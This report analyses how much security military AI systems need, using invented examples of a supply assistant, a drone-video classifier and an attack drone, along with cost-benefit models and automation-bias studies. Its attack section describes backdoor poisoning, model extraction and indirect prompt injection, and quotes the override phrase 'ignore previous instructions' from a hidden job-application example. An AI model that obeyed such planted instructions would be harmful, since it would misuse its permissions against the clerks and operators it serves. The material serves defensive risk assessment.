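# How Much Security Is Enough for Military AI

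## Military AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft paperwork, search sensor data and, increasingly, guide weapons. Military AI security means protecting these systems from people who want to make them fail, steal what they contain or turn them against their users. Much of it is ordinary cybersecurity, such as passwords, encryption and software updates. The rest comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. Protection takes money and time, and it can make a system slower or less accurate, so a military cannot give every AI system the strongest protection. To decide how much each one needs, the military must first know what the system consists of and what an attacker could do to it.

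The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) defines AI systems broadly, to include any software on physical hardware that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication. Both a chatbot and a missile seeker that recognises ships fit this definition. Recent American documents may call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use those terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The US standards agency, NIST, accordingly retitled one of its projects *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). Older documents keep the old wording, and some agencies still say AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Elsewhere, "superintelligence"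 usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

### Three example systems

Three invented systems will serve as examples throughout.

System A is an assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes replies to requests. It runs in a commercial cloud, and its users reach it over an unclassified military network. For example, a supply clerk types that a workshop needs forty brake assemblies by the end of the month. The assistant looks up part numbers, past orders and e-mails from suppliers, then drafts a supply request, which the clerk checks and submits.

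System B is an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures. It runs on a server at a ground station and scans video from surveillance drones, drawing a box around anything that resembles a vehicle and attaching a confidence score. Analysts look at the flagged frames and decide what is there.

System C is a small attack drone. Its operator watches the drone's camera feed over a radio link and picks a target. The onboard software then tracks the target and steers towards it, even if jamming (hostile radio noise) cuts the link. C cannot switch to a target of its own choosing, and the operator cannot call it off once the link is lost.

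### The layers of an AI system

DoD divides a deployed system into the model and an "infrastructure layer" of computing power, storage and networking that hosts the model and acts as a security wrapper around it. Cyber agencies from New Zealand, Britain, the United States and several other countries used more categories in joint guidance of March 2026. That guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Adding the people who operate the system to this list gives a workable set of layers.

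| Layer | A: supply assistant | B: vehicle classifier | C: attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text from the open internet; at the time of use, catalogues, old orders and supplier e-mails | Labelled frames from earlier flights; live drone video | Labelled images and flight recordings; the drone's own camera feed |
| Trained model | Large language model from a commercial vendor | Image classifier | Compact tracking model |
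| Surrounding software | Chat window, document search | Video decoder, analysts' display | Flight control, target-selection screen |
| Hardware | Cloud servers | Ground-station server | On-board computer, camera, battery |
| Network | Unclassified military network | Video downlink, station network | Radio link, until jamming cuts it |
| Operators | Supply clerk | Video analysts | Drone operator |

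Two of these layers, the data and the model, set AI apart from other military software. Developers often keep a whole training set in one place so that the training process can fetch it efficiently, but this also makes it a convenient target. NCSC-NZ advise organisations to consider what else an outsider could derive from the data. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until inputs lead to useful outputs. An engineer can inspect a conventional program line by line for tampering, but weights are hard to inspect this way, and a malicious change may stay hidden until somebody tests for it.

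Suppliers are involved throughout the table. A's owners, for example, did not build the language model and do not own the servers. DoD therefore lists poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and vulnerable vendor clouds among the risks a military takes on when it buys an AI system.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide the possible losses into losses of confidentiality, integrity, and availability. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the information, integrity means nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means users can get it reliably and in time.

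A model loses confidentiality when an outsider obtains its weights, its training data, or its inputs and outputs. An enemy might obtain a copy of B's classifier, or the old surveillance footage it was trained on, which would show where the drones had been flying. Integrity losses are harder to notice because the system keeps running and its output looks normal, even though the output is wrong in a way that suits the attacker. For example, B might miss a column of trucks, or A might put the wrong delivery address on an order.

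A system loses availability when it stops, or when it answers too late to matter. A trained model can also lose it in less obvious ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, describes how an attacker can corrupt the training data so badly that the model performs poorly on everything, which makes the service useless even though the server is still running. It also describes energy-latency attacks, which feed a model inputs that take far more computation than normal. DoD notes that confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI systems, but that availability also matters because forces in an operation need their information on time.

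Researchers tend to write "privacy" where security staff would write "confidentiality". For generative AI (models that produce text or images, such as A's), Vassilev and colleagues also add a category of their own called misuse, in which someone gets a model to produce output that its developer tried to block. This category does not apply to what they call predictive AI, which B and C run on.

### Kinds of attack

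In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input without changing the model. The standard example is a photograph of a truck altered so slightly that a person still sees a truck, but the classifier returns a different label. An enemy of B or C would seldom be able to edit the video, so they would have to alter the object itself with paint, stickers or netting. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers, but success in an experiment does not show that such attacks would work in the field. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attacker) can calculate which alterations should work. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and watch the results, or practise on a substitute model and hope that the alterations also work on the real one.

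Poisoning happens earlier, usually during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. The damage can be general or limited to a few chosen cases. In the stealthiest version, called a backdoor, the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose somebody adds pictures of vehicles with a certain mark on the roof to B's training set, all labelled as empty ground. B might then score well in every routine test and still ignore any vehicle that carries the mark. The attacker has to plant the pattern in the training data and later display it to the drone. NCSC-NZ warns that the size of datasets makes poisoned entries hard to find, especially when the data was corrupted at the source.

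Model theft, also called extraction, can be done remotely. An attacker sends a deployed model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy, which usually performs much like the original but is not identical to it. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) classes extraction by query as an "oracle attack", along with attempts to reconstruct the training data from a model's answers. A cruder method is to steal the model file from a server or from the memory of a downed drone. Theft is often preparation for another attack, since anyone with a copy of B's classifier is a white-box attacker and can practise evading it in private.

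Language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job application with a concealed instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In A's case, a supplier's e-mail could contain a hidden instruction to name that supplier in every draft. The attacker needs no direct access to the assistant, and the attack harms a clerk who has only asked an innocent question.

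The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with old telephone networks, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could operate the exchange by whistling. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark some text as "data" or train a model to give it less weight, but these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). (SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.) The agency's researchers wrote that prompt injection may never be prevented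 as completely as SQL injection, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. They prefer to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with real permissions that an outsider can steer into using them on the outsider's behalf. On that view, A's permissions matter at least as much as how well it filters its e-mail.

An attacker may not need any of these techniques. Ordinary computer intrusion, through a stolen password or an unpatched server, can let an attacker copy the weights, relabel the training data or switch the service off. Vassilev and colleagues leave intrusion out of their catalogue because conventional cybersecurity already covers it, but they stress that many AI systems are exposed to both kinds of attack. The two can also overlap. A model file can carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads it, and NCSC-NZ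 cite research from 2025 in which such files were available on popular sharing platforms without triggering the security checks. Jamming, which attacks C's network layer, also requires no knowledge of AI. C's designers put the tracking model on board because they expected jamming.

### Security, safety and reliability

Suppose B misses a truck. The enemy may have draped the truck in a net whose pattern causes the classifier to fail. Or B may have missed it because it had snowed and B was trained on summer footage. The analysts see the same empty frame in both cases, but only the net is a security problem.

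Security deals with deliberate attacks, while safety deals with accidents. The European Defence Agency counts a risk as a safety risk if it may harm people, equipment or the environment through malfunction, human error or bad design. Reliability is a narrower concept, meaning the capacity to perform a given task accurately and predictably under given conditions. A reliable system can be unsafe, since C may track its target flawlessly and still kill a bystander who walks up after the link is lost. An unreliable system may do little harm, for example when A keeps getting part numbers wrong but the clerk keeps correcting them.

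Military AI systems can fail without being attacked. The agency's list includes data drift, in which the world changes after training and the model slowly gets worse at recognising it, and hardware faults that repeat, delay or corrupt data. It also includes operators who have relied on a system for so long that they can no longer do the job when it fails. NCSC-NZ discusses low-quality training data alongside poisoning, since either can degrade a model, but gives low-quality data no attack category because it is unintentional.

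A system's average performance in tests is a poor guide to its performance under attack, which depends on the worst case that an opponent can bring about. If B misses one vehicle in fifty on representative footage, its owners can expect roughly that rate next month, provided that conditions stay the same. But an attacker looks for whatever caused the one miss and arranges for it to happen every time.

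Safety and security overlap, however. An attack on C could cause the kind of death that safety engineers work to prevent, and the European Defence Agency includes protection of data against malicious tampering in its safety requirements.

### Controls, residual risk and authorisation

A control is a single protective measure, technical or procedural. DoD draws its controls from a standard government catalogue and indicates whether each suits the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The controls for systems in use include multi-factor login, encryption, restrictions on who may change the software, and staff training. One control, "fail in known state", requires a system that breaks down to end up in a condition its designers chose beforehand. This is especially relevant to C, because its designers have to decide what the drone does if it loses both the link and the target.

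Controls rarely remove a risk altogether. The clerk who checks A's drafts will catch many bad orders but will miss some at the end of a long shift. Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen controls are in place.

Authorisation is the formal decision that a system may operate with that residual risk. An authorising official makes the decision, and no DoD system may begin operating without it. DoD authorises the infrastructure layer rather than the model itself, but evidence about the model, such as its origin and security test results, goes into the same file. Adding a new model to an authorised system typically requires a new decision only if the risk has changed, and the official makes the final judgement on whether it has. Authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though DoD wants them to consider its performance figures. DoD concedes that there is currently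 "no one-size-fits-all answer to what cybersecurity criteria is ..." when officials decide how much protection to require.

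## What "enough" and "proportionate" mean

The usual view is that a military should require proportionate security, meaning protection whose strength and cost match the risk that the particular system carries. That risk combines the chance that an attack succeeds with the harm that would follow. A system has "enough" security once it reaches its required level, the strength of protection it must have before anyone may use it.

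People use "match" in two senses. In the loose sense, it means only that riskier systems get more protection. In the strict sense, it means that an organisation keeps adding protection only as long as each extra pound spent prevents more than a pound's worth of expected harm. Officials mostly use the loose sense and economists the strict one, and the two can lead to different decisions.

### Neighbouring standards

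Maximum security means the strongest protection anyone can build, whatever the expense or inconvenience. For system A, the supply assistant, it might mean blocking access to suppliers' e-mails. That would keep any instructions suppliers hid in the e-mails from reaching the assistant, but the clerk would have to read them and copy out the details by hand.

Compliance means having every control on a fixed list. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that contractors protect sensitive unclassified data, largely works this way. In July 2026 officials suspended its second phase, which would have brought in outside assessors, but kept self-assessment and some government checks. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies: "Compliance doesn't equal security."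 Davies objected that an assessment captures one moment while threats keep changing, and that CMMC leaves out the machinery on a production line. A factory that makes the on-board computer for system C, the attack drone, could therefore pass every item and still be open to sabotage.

Checklists also have defenders. The outside assessors asked how the government would prove that contractors follow the rules without them. Arrington (2026), *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, written by a former holder of Davies's post, opposes loosening the standard. An outsider can verify a list much more easily than a judgement about risk. The two approaches are compatible if somebody first works out what a system needs and then writes the list for it.

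British safety law has a rule that looks similar, "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test therefore favours safety. Suppose a control for system B, the vehicle classifier, costs £300,000 and would prevent £200,000 of expected harm. The owners could reject it on a strict comparison of cost and benefit, but under ALARP they would probably have to install it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

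Proportionality in the law of war is a separate matter. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule applies to each attack, regardless of who built the weapon or how well they secured it. Sending C at one lorry in a crowded market may break the rule even if C is perfectly secured. Poor security does not necessarily make an attack disproportionate either, for example if the target is a tank in an empty desert. Security affects the legal judgement only through the expected harm. If the commander knows that the enemy can divert C's tracker onto bystanders, the commander has to count the likely harm to them.

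### The British guidance card

*Measuring Security* is a discussion card for British defence project teams, made in collaboration with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory. Under the heading "How much security is enough?", it says the answer depends on what the system is for, what could happen if it fails, and how hostile its surroundings are. It also says security must be proportionate to the risk without impeding the system's functionality or efficiency.

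The card gives autonomous weapons and AI-driven surveillance platforms as examples of high-stakes applications, which need "stringent security measures" because failure could kill people, wreck an operation or escalate a conflict. Both B and C plausibly belong in that group, but B only draws boxes on video for analysts to check, while C flies into its target. A category such as "surveillance" is too coarse to set the required level of security for either.

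*Measuring Security* also recommends layered protection, which combines technical defences with audits, continuing threat assessments and updates, and resilience, the ability to keep working during a breach or recover quickly from one. Absolute security may be impossible, so the stated goal is to "minimise risks to an acceptable level" while the system can still perform its mission. That phrase combines two different instructions, to reduce risk as far as possible and to stop once it is acceptable. The card contains no scale for any of the three factors, no rule for combining them and no definition of "acceptable". But it is only a training tool meant to start conversations, and teams must still carry out an ethical risk assessment and follow JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI.

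### Section 1513 of the US defence act

The American statement is a law. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. It defines that AI broadly, to include the source code, weights, training data, details of the development methods and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

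The framework must be "risk-based", with security "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" that would arise if somebody stole the technology or tampered with it. This standard is narrower than the British one because it covers theft, which is a loss of confidentiality, and tampering, which is a loss of integrity, but not the jamming of C's radio link. Evasion is a doubtful case, since a patterned net over a truck fools B without changing anything inside B. Congress also told the department to cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including insider threats, staff training, supply chains, data poisoning, adversarial tampering, leaks, monitoring and incident reporting. The department may therefore count jamming and evasion, but the proportionality clause does not require it to. A companion provision, the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide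 AI security policy that covers prompt injection and model extraction by name, but it has no proportionality clause.

Section 1513 also requires the department to give priority to the most highly capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements on contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Under US law, these include systems that handle classified information, support intelligence work, command forces or form part of a weapon, but exclude routine logistics software. C would therefore qualify and A would not. Ranking by capability could instead put A above C, because A runs on a vendor's large language model, whose weights a foreign state might badly want, while C carries a compact tracker of much less interest to a thief.

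The law partly addresses this. As far as practicable, the department must tailor its requirements narrowly to the specific technology and calibrate them to the different tasks of developing, deploying, storing and hosting it. The vendor that stores the weights of A's model could face the strictest requirements, while a firm that hosts only A's document search could face lighter ones.

Congress also told the Secretary to consider what the requirements would cost the department and how they would affect the country's security and technological lead. Where feasible, the requirements must allow "trade space analysis", a transparent comparison of competing demands. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. The law provides no method for comparing, for example, a month's delay with a stolen model, so the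 result depends heavily on who does the weighing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the clause with a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Hegseth that included the line "speed wins". They expect the department to tend to favour speed and urge Congress to check that its cost-benefit analysis is rigorous.

It is unclear whether the department has produced any of this. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The section does require a status update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the date has passed but does not report whether the update arrived. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that the department delivered the update,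 finished the framework or changed its contract rules. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence of failure, because the law does not require anyone to publish the update.

The framework's basis is also unsettled. Congress wanted the department to build on existing standards as far as possible, including CMMC, which is being reformed. In late October, the reform task force had only outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

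### The argument for proportionality

The British card and the American law both take it for granted that security should be proportionate. The argument behind that assumption has four premises:

1. Protection has costs. It uses up money and specialists' time, delays the system and may make it work less well.
2. Risks differ between systems, because some are easier to attack than others and some do more harm when they fail.
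3. The same effort removes more risk in some places than in others, and as a rule each further addition in one place removes less than the one before.
4. An armed force should want the total of harm suffered and costs paid to be as small as possible.

Effort should therefore go where it reduces risk the most, and should stop when another measure would cost more than the harm it prevents.

Without the third premise, the second would seem to show that the riskiest system should always come first. Suppose engineers have twenty days to spend on A and C. The worst threat to C may be a new kind of jammer, and twenty days of work would do almost nothing against it. In two days, they could stop A from reading e-mails from unknown senders, which would close the easiest route for hidden instructions. C is still the more dangerous system, but the engineers would do more good by starting with A.

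The fourth premise is a value judgement that people can reject. Someone who believes that bystanders have a right to protection from a hijacked drone, whatever the cost, will not accept that a saving elsewhere outweighs that right.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment*, a 2002 paper by the University of Maryland economists Gordon and Loeb, expressed the strict reading mathematically. It models a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information. The information's vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds against the present defences. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attack. Extra spending on security is z. If z is zero, the firm's expected loss is vL.

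One version of the model assumes that spending reduces the expected loss to vL/(az + 1), where a measures how much each pound achieves. The firm then wants the value of z that makes the total of remaining loss and spending as small as possible:

vL/(az + 1) + z

Suppose that B's owners are certain an attack will come. They put v at 0.4, L at £10 million and a at 0.00001 per pound, so their expected loss is £4 million. The first £100,000 of spending halves it to £2 million. The second £100,000 brings it down only to about £1.33 million. They should stop at the point where one more pound prevents exactly one pound of loss, which is where avL/(az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives:

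z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Here avL is 40 and its square root is about 6.32, so the best amount to spend is about £532,000. That spending cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 40% to about 6% and leaves an expected loss of about £632,000. Another £100,000 would prevent only about £86,000 of loss. If the owners spent £2 million instead, the expected loss would fall to about £190,000, but the total of spending and expected loss would rise from £1.16 million to £2.19 million. At the best spending level, an authorising official would have to accept the £632,000 as residual risk.

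An ALARP rule would raise spending. If, for example, the owners counted every pound of harm three times, the best spending would be about £995,000 and the remaining loss about £365,000.

With a held at the same value, other levels of risk give these results:

| Expected loss before spending | Best spending | Spending as share of expected loss | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | Nothing | 0% | £90,000 |
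| £400,000 | £100,000 | 25% | £200,000 |
| £4 million | £532,000 | 13% | £632,000 |
| £40 million | £1.9 million | 5% | £2 million |

"Proportionate" security spending rises with risk, but much more slowly than in direct proportion. An owner with ten times the expected loss, £40 million instead of £4 million, should spend only about three and a half times as much. An owner whose expected loss is below £100,000 should spend nothing extra, because even the first pound would prevent less than a pound of loss.

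More vulnerability does not always justify more spending either. Gordon and Loeb used a second formula, in which spending reduces the chance of a successful attack to v raised to the power az + 1. Suppose v is 0.999 and L is again £10 million. The first £100,000 lowers the chance of success to about 0.998 and prevents only about £10,000 of loss, so the best spending is zero even though a successful attack is almost certain. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) plots a case where the best spending is zero both when vulnerability is very low, because the information is already safe enough, and when it is very high, because protection costs too much. A military whose system is that vulnerable still has choices outside the model, such as leaving the system in the depot or redesigning it, as C's designers did by putting the tracking software on board.

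The model's best-known result is that, for both formulas, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (1/e, where e is about 2.718). B's owners, with an expected loss of £4 million, should spend at most about £1.47 million. The version of the first formula used here has a lower ceiling of 25%, which the second row of the table reaches.

The ceiling holds only if protection follows one of the two "broad classes" of formula that Gordon and Loeb studied, in which each extra pound adds less protection than the last. The owner must also be risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss of £1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing £10 million. The size of the loss and the chance of an attack must stay fixed, and z must count only spending beyond the existing defences.

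Military protection often breaks the first condition because it is indivisible. Suppose tamper-proof casings for a fleet of C drones would cost £3.9 million and eliminate a £4 million expected loss, while half a casing would do nothing. The casings are worth buying even at 97.5% of the expected loss, so it would be a mistake to reject them for exceeding the 37% ceiling.

### Objections from war

The most obvious objection is that losses in war are not monetary. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes L as a loss to the firm, used to calculate expected value. The death of a bystander killed by C is not a loss to the firm that built C, so a defence ministry would have to add that death to L deliberately. It would also have to put a price on a lost battle or an exposed source, and there is nowhere to look up those prices.

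A ministry with a fixed budget can compare measures by how many deaths or missed vehicles each would prevent per pound, without deciding what a death is worth. It still has to compare different harms when the same money could protect either A's supply records or the people near C. If it stops short of maximum protection for C, it has accepted some risk to life in exchange for a saving, even if it never puts a price on a death. British transport planners make the same kind of trade openly when they assign a money value to preventing a road death. Those who think some protections should never be traded away would do better to set a minimum level first and apply proportionality only above it.

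The first formula is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing £40 billion has an expected loss of £4 million, the same as B's, so the formula again recommends spending £532,000. But a ministry can absorb a £10 million loss, while a £40 billion loss might decide a war. The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is £40 million and the best spending is £1.9 million, and the owners could not determine which probability is right from any realistic record of past incidents.

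Rough estimates are enough for ordinary losses, because if B's owners spend half or double the best amount, their total bill rises by only about a fifth. For catastrophes, they could count very large losses as larger than they are, or set a minimum level of security for any system whose failure could be disastrous. The top level in Section 1513 resembles such a minimum, though it depends on how capable the AI is and how much it interests attackers.

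Either method needs a limit, because a planner can imagine how almost any failure might lead to catastrophe. Suppose A puts the wrong address on an order for brakes, the brakes never arrive, a convoy stalls and the army loses a battle. If a story like that were enough to justify maximum security, every system would need it and proportionality would be meaningless. The planner should have to show how the failure would lead to the disaster and how likely each step is, including the chance that somebody notices the missing brakes.

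The Gordon-Loeb model also assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same however much the defender spends. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets attacks arrive in bursts instead. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who pursues their own gains. With such an attacker, the best spending can jump between "all in" and "none" as the initial vulnerability changes, and a defender may do best to spend up to the entire potential loss. For B that would be as much as £10 million, nearly nineteen times the earlier answer. The original model recommends too little spending over broad ranges of vulnerability. A plausible reason is that money spent on defences an attacker still finds worth breaking is partly wasted, while slightly stronger defences may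 deter the attack altogether.

Of the three objections, this one does the most damage to the model's figures, especially the 37% ceiling, but the four premises still hold. The defender still compares the cost of protection with the harm it prevents, but must now estimate the attacker's goals and resources before setting a budget. The rational attacker is also an idealisation. A firm's attackers may give up when a break-in costs more than it earns, but a state at war may pay far more than a target's monetary value to disable it on the right day.

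## Intended use: task, authority and human review

Intended use is the first of the British card's three factors and the one a military controls most directly. It is the task, setting and authority for which an official has approved a system. The same software can have several intended uses. A program that finds vehicles in video could count lorries for a traffic survey or pick targets for artillery, and an enemy who can fool it gains far more when it is picking targets.

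### The parts of intended use

The task covers what the system takes in, what it produces and who receives the result. For system B, the vehicle classifier, "supports intelligence" is too vague, but "draws boxes on drone video for analysts, who decide what is there" is precise enough.

Operating conditions include the place, the weather and the state of the network, and they can affect a system's accuracy. Maven, the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old, but this kind of unreliability is also a security problem, because if B often misses vehicles in fog, its owners will struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary miss.

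Authority is what the system is allowed to do without a further human decision. System A, the supply assistant, may draft an order but not submit it. An attacker who takes control of a system gains its authority, so that authority largely determines how valuable the attack is to them.

The time available to correct an error runs from the wrong output to the resulting harm. This time is useful only if somebody can notice the error and act on it before the harm occurs. System C, the attack drone, may fly for another minute after jamming cuts its radio link, but the operator cannot intervene during that minute.

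Finally, a mission may depend on the system heavily or hardly at all. If A goes down, the clerk can fill in the form by hand. Dependence tends to grow without anyone deciding it should, because a unit that trusts a tool moves people to other work and stops practising the old method.

### Degree of control in MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers already have a way to grade authority and the chance of correction. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's system-safety standard, assigns each software function to one of five control categories. It then crosses the category with the severity of the mishap, or accident, that the function could cause. The result is a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5, which sets how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the function. NDIA, an American defence industry association, has published slides with the full matrix:

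| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: supplies information that people use in decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
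| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the hazard in C's tracking function is that it drifts from a lorry to a bystander after the link is lost. The control category is 1 because nobody can intervene, and the severity is catastrophic because somebody could die. The top left cell gives an index of 1, which requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 would not require the code analysis. If the engineers leave the work unfinished, the programme must record the function's contribution to the hazard as a high risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

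Now suppose the designers add a separate circuit that disarms the warhead whenever the tracker's aim jumps suddenly. That moves the function to category 2, but the index stays at 1. When a mishap could kill, the standard does not ease its requirements just because there is an opportunity to intervene. It eases them starting at category 3, where the software cannot complete the dangerous action alone.

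According to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard uses severity and control because engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware. The same reasoning suits security, where the chance of an attack is at least as hard to estimate. But the standard deals with accidents, and its index sets how much analysis and testing is required, not how strong the protection must be. Code analysis, the extra demand at index 1, also reveals little about a trained model's weights. The matrix can show that C's tracker deserves more scrutiny than B's display, but not whether C's owners should encrypt the drone's memory.

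### A software rule that varies with use

A newer American rule also depends on what the software does. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) instruction in force since 8 September, covers AI tools that write code. All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A human must also review and approve any change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it.

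Two changes written by the same tool may therefore come under different rules. The colour of a box is trivial in A's chat window, but on C's screen it may show the operator which vehicle the drone has locked onto. Classifying the change correctly requires knowing how people use the screen.

The instruction applies the same idea to AI systems themselves. For each AI-enabled capability, the responsible part of the department must determine the risk of that use, set performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the capability meets them, and keep monitoring those benchmarks afterwards. The instruction's AI provisions do not set a minimum time for human review or require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer who used the tool, so a tired programmer could approve a change they had requested themselves in ten seconds.

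### When a human reviewer lowers the required level

In principle, a system needs less security if a human checks its output, because an attack then does harm only if it fools both the system and the reviewer. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, B's owners, facing an expected loss of £4 million, should have spent about £532,000 on protection. If analysts could prevent nine-tenths of that loss, the remaining £400,000 would justify spending only £100,000. If they could prevent three-tenths, the best spending would still be about £429,000. The saving depends on how much the reviewers catch during an attack, which may be far less than on an ordinary day.

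For the discount to be real, the reviewer first needs enough time. A clerk who has an hour to check five drafts can look up each part number, but given two hundred, will mostly submit them without checking.

The reviewer also needs independent information that the attacker has not altered or hidden. If a supplier's e-mail has misled A, checking the draft against the same e-mail will confirm the error. The problem is worse for B because its analysts look only at frames that B has flagged. If a patterned net hides a truck from B, they have nothing to review. They can reject false alarms, but they provide almost no protection against missed vehicles, the failure an enemy is most likely to want.

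Lastly, the reviewer must be in the habit of disagreeing. Someone who has accepted five hundred correct outputs in a row may have stopped checking them. The commander also has to tolerate the delay when the reviewer objects, even when the objection turns out to be wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, has contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification played a part in two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

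*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes that case and reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most of these ten rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Sometimes participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and sometimes that it was still being tested.

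When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. People changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. These figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right.

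In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%), against 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) for the comparison group. The uncertainty is considerable, but the difference is statistically significant.

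Even at the better rate, people gave way to bad advice about one time in twelve. The risk is probably higher for a reviewer who starts with the right answer because, judging by the number of trials, the calculation seems to have included people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no right answer to abandon.

It is unclear how far the result extends to serving troops. The cadets were volunteers, they had more AI training than most soldiers, and they took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. B's analysts would make that error if an enemy hid a truck from the classifier.

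Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and for ordinary errors it may be, but under attack that trust could be a weakness. If B had a backdoor, analysts would accept its output because of its good record in routine tests, even when the enemy used the trigger. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the same paper cites, similarly found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

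Teaching reviewers to distrust the machine would not solve the problem. The paper gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Reviewers need time and independent information to tell good output from bad.

### The school in Minab

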